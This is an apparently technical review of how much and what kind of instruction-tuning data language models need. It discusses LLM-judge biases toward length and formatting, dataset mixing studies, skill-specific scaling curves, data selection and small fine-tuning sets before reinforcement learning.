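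Studies disagree on whether newer judges still favour longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length, below 0.011 for every judge, though they warn that they used only one judging prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge would call a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer answer by 40 percentage points and Llama 3.3 by 44, while GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. All four models were among the 21 judges, so the disagreement must come from the method. Soumik's test isolates length better, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer may also be better or worse in substance.

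Soumik found a still larger effect for formatting. When the content was the same, four of five judges favoured an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose by 40 to 76 points. The fifth, GPT-4o, was again close to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges that favoured formatting chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Neither study included the 2023 version of GPT-4 that judged the MPT models, so its bias remains unknown.

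Because GPT-4 had to pick a winner, even a slight bias, such as one toward bullet points, could have decided comparisons between equally good answers. When Zhao and colleagues allowed ties, GPT-4 judged about a quarter of the comparisons between their long-example model and the LIMA model to be ties. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a quarter of the MPT comparisons were also ties and that the LIMA model won all of them on style. Without those wins, it would still beat the 30B subset model, 54.5% to 20.5%, but it would lose the other three comparisons, including the one with the full Instruct model at 30B (35.7% to 39.3%).

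### Errors that judges overlook

A judge's preference for style would matter less if the judge also marked down mistakes. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4. They took one high-scoring model's answers, altered them all in the same way and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

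| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers introduced the factual errors by hand, for instance by changing "always" to "never". A single error in a long answer may deserve only a modest penalty, and a small judge may not have known the correct fact. Compression may also have removed helpful explanation, although the instructions were to keep every factual claim. Even so, a scale that penalizes brevity almost five times as much as factual error is hard to defend. Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to score separate qualities as well as give an overall verdict. The overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

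They also compared models tuned on datasets of very different sizes. Models tuned on larger datasets tended to score higher on benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety. Only the judged score did not follow this trend. A model tuned on 330,000 examples from the Tulu collection beat one tuned on 450,000 from the Magpie collection in all three benchmark categories, but its judged score was 4.3, compared with 18.0 for the Magpie model.

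*LIMIT* also shows a split between benchmarks and judge, but its results on dataset size are the opposite. Its benchmark averages barely changed between the subset and the full set, while the judge's preference at 30B rose considerably. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Feuer and colleagues' datasets differed in source as well as size and ran to millions of examples, whereas the *LIMIT* subset came from the full set. Still, both give reason not to assume that size affects both kinds of score in the same way.

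Later work on a narrower task also suggests that judges miss changes in substance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They then edited the claims, sometimes changing only the wording and sometimes changing the meaning, such as by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Consistent verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a judge bases them on the right thing. These judges assessed single claims, so the percentages do not apply to choosing between two answers.

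Jha and colleagues justify using GPT-4 by its agreement with human judgements. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that such agreement establishes little when the human ratings are inconsistent, since researchers often define criteria such as fluency differently or not at all. They also argue that the superficial alignment hypothesis encouraged the use of model judges, by making human feedback seem less necessary. Using model judges to test the hypothesis itself risks circularity. If a small training set mainly teaches style, a judge that mainly rewards style will make the set look sufficient, whether or not the answers have become more useful.

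Agreement figures can mislead in other ways. Norman and colleagues report that judges agreed with human votes on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot comparisons, about 80% to 85% of the time, but that correcting for chance lowers the figure by 33 to 41 points. Most of that drop probably comes from ties, which Norman and colleagues exclude from the raw figure. With three equally likely verdicts, the chance correction alone would reduce 85% agreement to (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, well above the 0.48 they report.

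Human votes may also follow style. Dubois and colleagues say AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first because people showed similar biases in the data the developers had examined. Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench from surface features alone. A judge can therefore agree with people partly because both favor the same style. Jha and colleagues report no human ratings of the MPT models' answers, so they rely on other studies even for evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people.

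## Choosing what to train on: mixing datasets and adding examples

GPT-4 preferred answers from the models trained on LIMA, but training on the Instruct subsets led to better benchmark scores, so Jha and colleagues combined the two kinds of data. Their mixture for MPT-7B had 6,000 examples, 5,000 of them from Instruct-v1, and their mixture for MPT-30B had 2,000, half of them from Instruct-v3. They write in the abstract that mixing "optimizes performance on both evaluation paradigms".

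### What the mixture achieved

The last two rows of the table give the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each model to the LIMA model of the same size.

| | LIMA set | Mixture | Instruct subset | Full Instruct set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet average, 7B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.356 | 0.360 |
| Gauntlet average, 30B | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.466 | 0.461 |
| Preferred to LIMA model, 7B | – | 65.1% | 40.9% | 45.3% |
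| Preferred to LIMA model, 30B | – | 46.7% | 20.5% | 39.3% |

On the benchmarks, the mixture's average at both sizes is about halfway between those of the LIMA set and the Instruct subset. The mixture is therefore a compromise, and "optimizes" is too strong a word for these results. Jha and colleagues also report only one ratio of the two datasets at each size, which is not enough to identify an optimum.

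At 30B, the mixture trails the subset mainly on reading comprehension, where it scored 0.512 and the subset 0.582. It also trails on language understanding, 0.484 to 0.517, but small leads in the other three categories roughly offset that. The reading result is a little surprising because the mixture contains all 1,000 of the subset's examples, and the model saw each one six times in both runs. Adding the LIMA examples seems to have removed about 70% of the subset's reading gain over the base model. At 7B, the mixture trails the subset by only 0.007, which could easily be noise.

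The preference results are better, at least at 7B, where the mixture clearly beat the LIMA model and neither Instruct model had. At 30B, the mixture's 46.7% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so it roughly ties with the LIMA set. Jha and colleagues describe the mixture's improvement over the Instruct models as huge at both sizes. That is fair at 7B and, at 30B, for the comparison with the Instruct subset. But the 30B mixture leads the full Instruct-v3 by 7.4 points, which is about as large as the margin of error on the difference.

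The 30B mixture did much worse on prompts from the Instruct-v3 test set. GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model in 66.9% of those comparisons, even though half of the mixture's training examples were Instruct-style. The mixed model may have learned to match its style to the prompt, writing long answers to LIMA-style questions and short answers to Instruct-style ones. The short answers would then lose if GPT-4 favours length, but this is only a guess without the lengths of the answers. At 7B, GPT-4 still preferred the mixture on the Instruct-v3 prompts.

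The 7B result is also confounded, because the mixture had six times as many examples as the LIMA set and the model trained on it for 500 updates instead of 83. More training alone does not win GPT-4's preference, since the Instruct subset model trained for 417 updates and lost. But the 7B LIMA model may have had too little training to learn the LIMA style well, and a longer run on the LIMA set alone might then have done as well as the mixture. At 30B, where the mixture had only twice as many examples and updates, its advantage disappeared. A mixture of 500 examples from each source would have separated the effect of the kind of data from the effect of its quantity.

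### Mixing can also cost something

About a month after *LIMIT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested mixtures more systematically in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They took 20,000 examples from each of three datasets: Alpaca for general requests, CodeAlpaca for programming, and P3, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They tuned Llama-2 models on every combination of the three, then measured the average score on six benchmarks and the pass rate on a programming test called HumanEval. To measure chat quality, they had GPT-4 grade one answer at a time on eight criteria.

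| Training data | Benchmarks (7B / 13B) | Chat quality (7B / 13B) | HumanEval (7B / 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 / 58.8 | – | 13.7 / 15.4 |
| Alpaca | 56.9 / 61.0 | 60.6 / 64.0 | 13.5 / 15.1 |
| P3 | 58.2 / 61.1 | 45.8 / 47.8 | 4.6 / 0.3 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 56.9 / 61.0 | 58.2 / 61.0 | 13.8 / 8.3 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 56.1 / 59.5 | 61.2 / 65.6 | 17.5 / 17.1 |

P3 and Alpaca reproduce the split in *LIMIT*. P3's academic tasks gave a better benchmark average than Alpaca at 7B, but much worse chat scores at both sizes. Adding P3 to Alpaca left the benchmark average unchanged and lowered chat scores by two to three points. The mixture had twice as many examples as Alpaca alone, so a shortage of data cannot explain the loss. Code examples were a better addition than P3 for chat, but they lowered the benchmark average slightly.

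The separate grades suggest why the P3 model scored lower with GPT-4 as judge. At 7B, it scored about the same as the Alpaca model on logical correctness (47.2 against 47.6), but far lower on completeness (29.0 against 48.0), readability (64.4 against 88.0) and factuality (40.0 against 55.4). Much of the gap therefore looks like a penalty for bare answers, though the factuality scores suggest that this doesn't explain all of it.

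Wang and colleagues also varied the number of examples in the three-way mixture, and benchmark scores levelled off above about 10,000. That is far fewer than Flan's 15 million examples but several times more than *LIMIT* used.

### Which skills keep improving

An average over many benchmarks can level off while one skill is still improving. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, therefore looked at skills separately. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets ranging from 100 examples to as many as 15,000, using one kind of task at a time. For each model and task, they fitted accuracy P to the number of examples D with a power law:

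P = a · D^(1/b)

Using ten times as many examples then multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/b), so the curve is nearly flat when b is large. The table lists this factor for the published values of b.

| Skill (training data) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| Questions needing two facts (SubQA) | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Programming (StarCoder Self-Align) | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
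| Following constraints (Conifer) | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Following constraints (Dolly) | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Maths gains the most from extra data. On the fitted curve, Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score rises from about 36% with 100 examples to 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The curve for Dolly, which makes up a quarter of Instruct-v1, is almost flat. If *LIMIT*'s tests mostly measured skills that improve little with more data, it is unsurprising that models trained on its subsets scored about the same as those trained on the full sets.

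To find out what the extra maths examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. This partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the models learned the format from very little data, but it counts against the stronger claim that a small set is enough for the whole task.

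The power laws share a weakness with *LIMIT*. Every model trained for three epochs, so the larger sets also brought more updates (375 for 1,000 examples and about 1,400 for 7,500). *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the two effects by training two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 or 15,000 examples for one, two or four epochs. Only fresh examples lowered the loss. This suggests that new examples have an effect of their own, although the experiment measured loss and covered a narrow range of sizes. Repetition was also harmful in one case, where Qwen3-8B was fully tuned on customer-support data and its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit constraints, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

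Raghavendra and colleagues also compared Llama-3-8B tuned on the LIMA set with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples of the task. They used GPT-4o, with the judging prompt from *LIMA*, to choose between the two models' answers.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA set | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
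| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA model, which was usually wrong, presumably because its chattier answers were more attractive than the task model's terse chains of sub-questions. Some of the accuracy gap may be due to format, because the LIMA model was not trained to end with an answer that scoring software can find, but format is unlikely to explain the whole 32-point gap. On SubQA, the judge's preference agreed with accuracy. A developer who saw only the preference rate could not tell whether the judge had preferred the more accurate model.

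### A larger experiment, and a conflict over academic data

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of dataset choice in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten datasets. For the main comparison they drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, so differences in the number of examples don't complicate the results as they do in *LIMIT*'s 7B experiments. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering maths, programming, knowledge, exams and chat.

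For three of the base models, Harada and colleagues also compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 and found no consistent advantage in accuracy for the larger sets. This is good support for *LIMIT*'s claim about size. It does not contradict the power laws for maths, because accuracy could still rise steadily on one test without a consistent advantage across many datasets and tests. They also suggest that 20,000 examples can move a model away from the optimum. This relies on a two-dimensional map of the models, where those with more training data are more often near the edge, but position on such a map is weak evidence of quality.

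Harada and colleagues' results on the kind of data fit *LIMIT* less well. The LIMA set brought only small gains compared with Alpaca and UltraChat, another chat dataset. Academic tasks from FLAN lowered scores on most tests, and the one exception they name is Natural Questions, whose training questions were part of the FLAN data. *LIMIT* attributes the Instruct models' benchmark scores to practice on academic tasks. If so, FLAN should have helped, especially since some of the FLAN examples came from BoolQ, HellaSwag and ARC, which all belong to the Eval Gauntlet.

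Different testing methods may explain part of the conflict. How a model writes its answers hardly matters on the Gauntlet's multiple-choice tests, where the prompt usually includes solved questions and the model writes nothing. Harada and colleagues mainly tested zero-shot, with no solved examples, and several of their tests require the model to write a solution. Their FLAN prompts listed no answer options, and the examples from the knowledge portion averaged 22 words, prompt included. A model with this training may answer a maths problem with a number and no working, or answer a multiple-choice question in words when the software expects a letter.

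Zero-shot testing cannot be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested zero-shot and P3 still raised their benchmark average. But their six benchmarks were all multiple-choice. On other tests, P3 cut the 13B model's HumanEval pass rate from 15.4% to 0.3% and gave the worst chat quality of any dataset. Four of Harada and colleagues' twelve tests are maths or programming and two are judged chat, so a dataset like P3 would probably have looked harmful there too. On MMLU, which both studies used, P3 raised the 7B model's score from 40.8 to 46.0 and slightly lowered the 13B model's, from 52.1 to 50.3.

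*LIMIT*'s explanation therefore seems right for tests that resemble the training tasks in both form and subject, but doubtful for other tests. Jha and colleagues left out the Gauntlet's programming category, where this sort of harm was most likely to appear.

Harada and colleagues also propose perplexity as a predictor of how much a dataset will help. Across models and tasks, datasets with low perplexity, meaning the base model already predicted them well, tended to bring larger gains. Similarity in meaning between the training data and the test predicted very little (a correlation of 0.11, not statistically significant). Maths data still helped most on maths, so similarity has some relevance, but it may be a poor guide if a developer uses it alone to choose examples.

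### Selected subsets

*LIMIT* drew its subsets at random, while many later papers try to select the best examples. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) put each candidate example into a prompt as a demonstration and measured how much easier it made related examples for the model. They then tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the top-scoring 10%, skipping near-duplicates.

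These subsets did better than the full datasets on most benchmarks and with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the subset of a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4 scored 63.5% on MMLU and 55.2% on GSM8K, compared with 61.8% and 47.5% when trained on the full data. With WizardLM, a dataset of harder, multi-step instructions, the full set did better on GSM8K for both base models, 55.4% to 52.8% for Llama and 32.4% to 29.4% for Mistral. The full WizardLM set also did better with Llama on AlpacaEval after the score was corrected for length, 14.75% to 13.13%, although it had done worse in the head-to-head judging, which was not corrected for length.

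The main comparisons include four other selection methods but no random 10% subset, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from choosing well and how much from training less. *LIMIT*'s results with random subsets suggest that training less could account for a considerable part of it.

Training on fewer examples can improve factual recall. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tuned five Llama models on factual questions and tested them without any reference text. Accuracy rose from 60 examples to 240 and then declined, and models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those trained on 240. The size of the decline depended on how well the base model had already learned the facts used for training. With 1,920 examples, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 12 points lower after training on facts the base model had not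 learned than after training on facts it had half learned. Ye and colleagues repeated their runs on different random samples, so chance in choosing the examples is unlikely to explain the results.

Some developers still use far more than a few hundred examples. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a final tuning phase of 512,000 examples, which came after a larger mixture had stopped bringing gains. The team chose examples similar to questions the model had got wrong. Compared with a random sample of the same size, this raised the average score by 1.5 points, with the largest gains in instruction following, competition maths and programming. Selection still mattered at that scale, but the team used it to improve a large dataset rather than to make do with a small one.

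### Small sets before reinforcement learning

Developers often follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The instruction examples then no longer have to teach the whole skill.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) took this to an extreme in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. They first tuned the model on eight three-line examples that had the right layout but nonsensical sums. After reinforcement learning, it solved 69.3% of test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% when it was first tuned on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% when it wasn't tuned first. Apparently, the tuning mainly had to teach the model the layout.

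The figure for eight examples is uncertain, however. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, and there is no obvious reason why training on wrong sums should work better, so the difference may be variation between runs. Larger sets of these bare examples, up to 256, nearly all beat the full solutions, which makes the general result more convincing. But the reinforcement learning used all 7,473 training problems with their answers. The method still needed a lot of data, but in the later stage, where each problem requires only a final answer and no worked solution.

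*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares tuning on one correct solution per maths problem with tuning on all the available ones, 23 on average. Tuning on all of them gave the best results when the model had 8 or 32 attempts, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. Several different solutions to one problem may show a model approaches it would not find by itself.

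### Deciding how much data to collect

A developer with 1,000 examples and some money left can buy more of the same kind or a different kind. Raghavendra and colleagues' curves allow a rough estimate of the return. Raising Llama-3-8B from 48% to 60% on GSM8K would take about 5,500 maths examples instead of 1,000, which may well be worth paying for. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows constraints, all 15,000 Dolly examples bring the model to about 49%, while 1,000 examples from Conifer, whose prompts contain many explicit constraints, bring it to over 55%, so changing the dataset is a better first step than enlarging it for this skill.

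Those slopes vary by model, most of all for programming, so it is safer to measure them on the model being trained than to rely on another model's. A developer can do this with little compute by training on random subsets of 250, 500 and 1,000 examples. If the score is still climbing at 1,000, more examples will probably help. The runs should have the same number of updates, or the developer may pay for new data when longer training would have been enough.

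The test must be able to detect the skill in question. For maths, programming and factual questions, that means checking the model's written answers against known ones, in the format that users will see and without solved examples in the prompt. A model judge, corrected for answer length, is more useful for advice and other open-ended writing. Anyone adding academic tasks to a chat dataset should also test a skill that neither dataset covers, since a benchmark average like the one in *LIMIT* would not have shown the collapse in programming that P3 caused.
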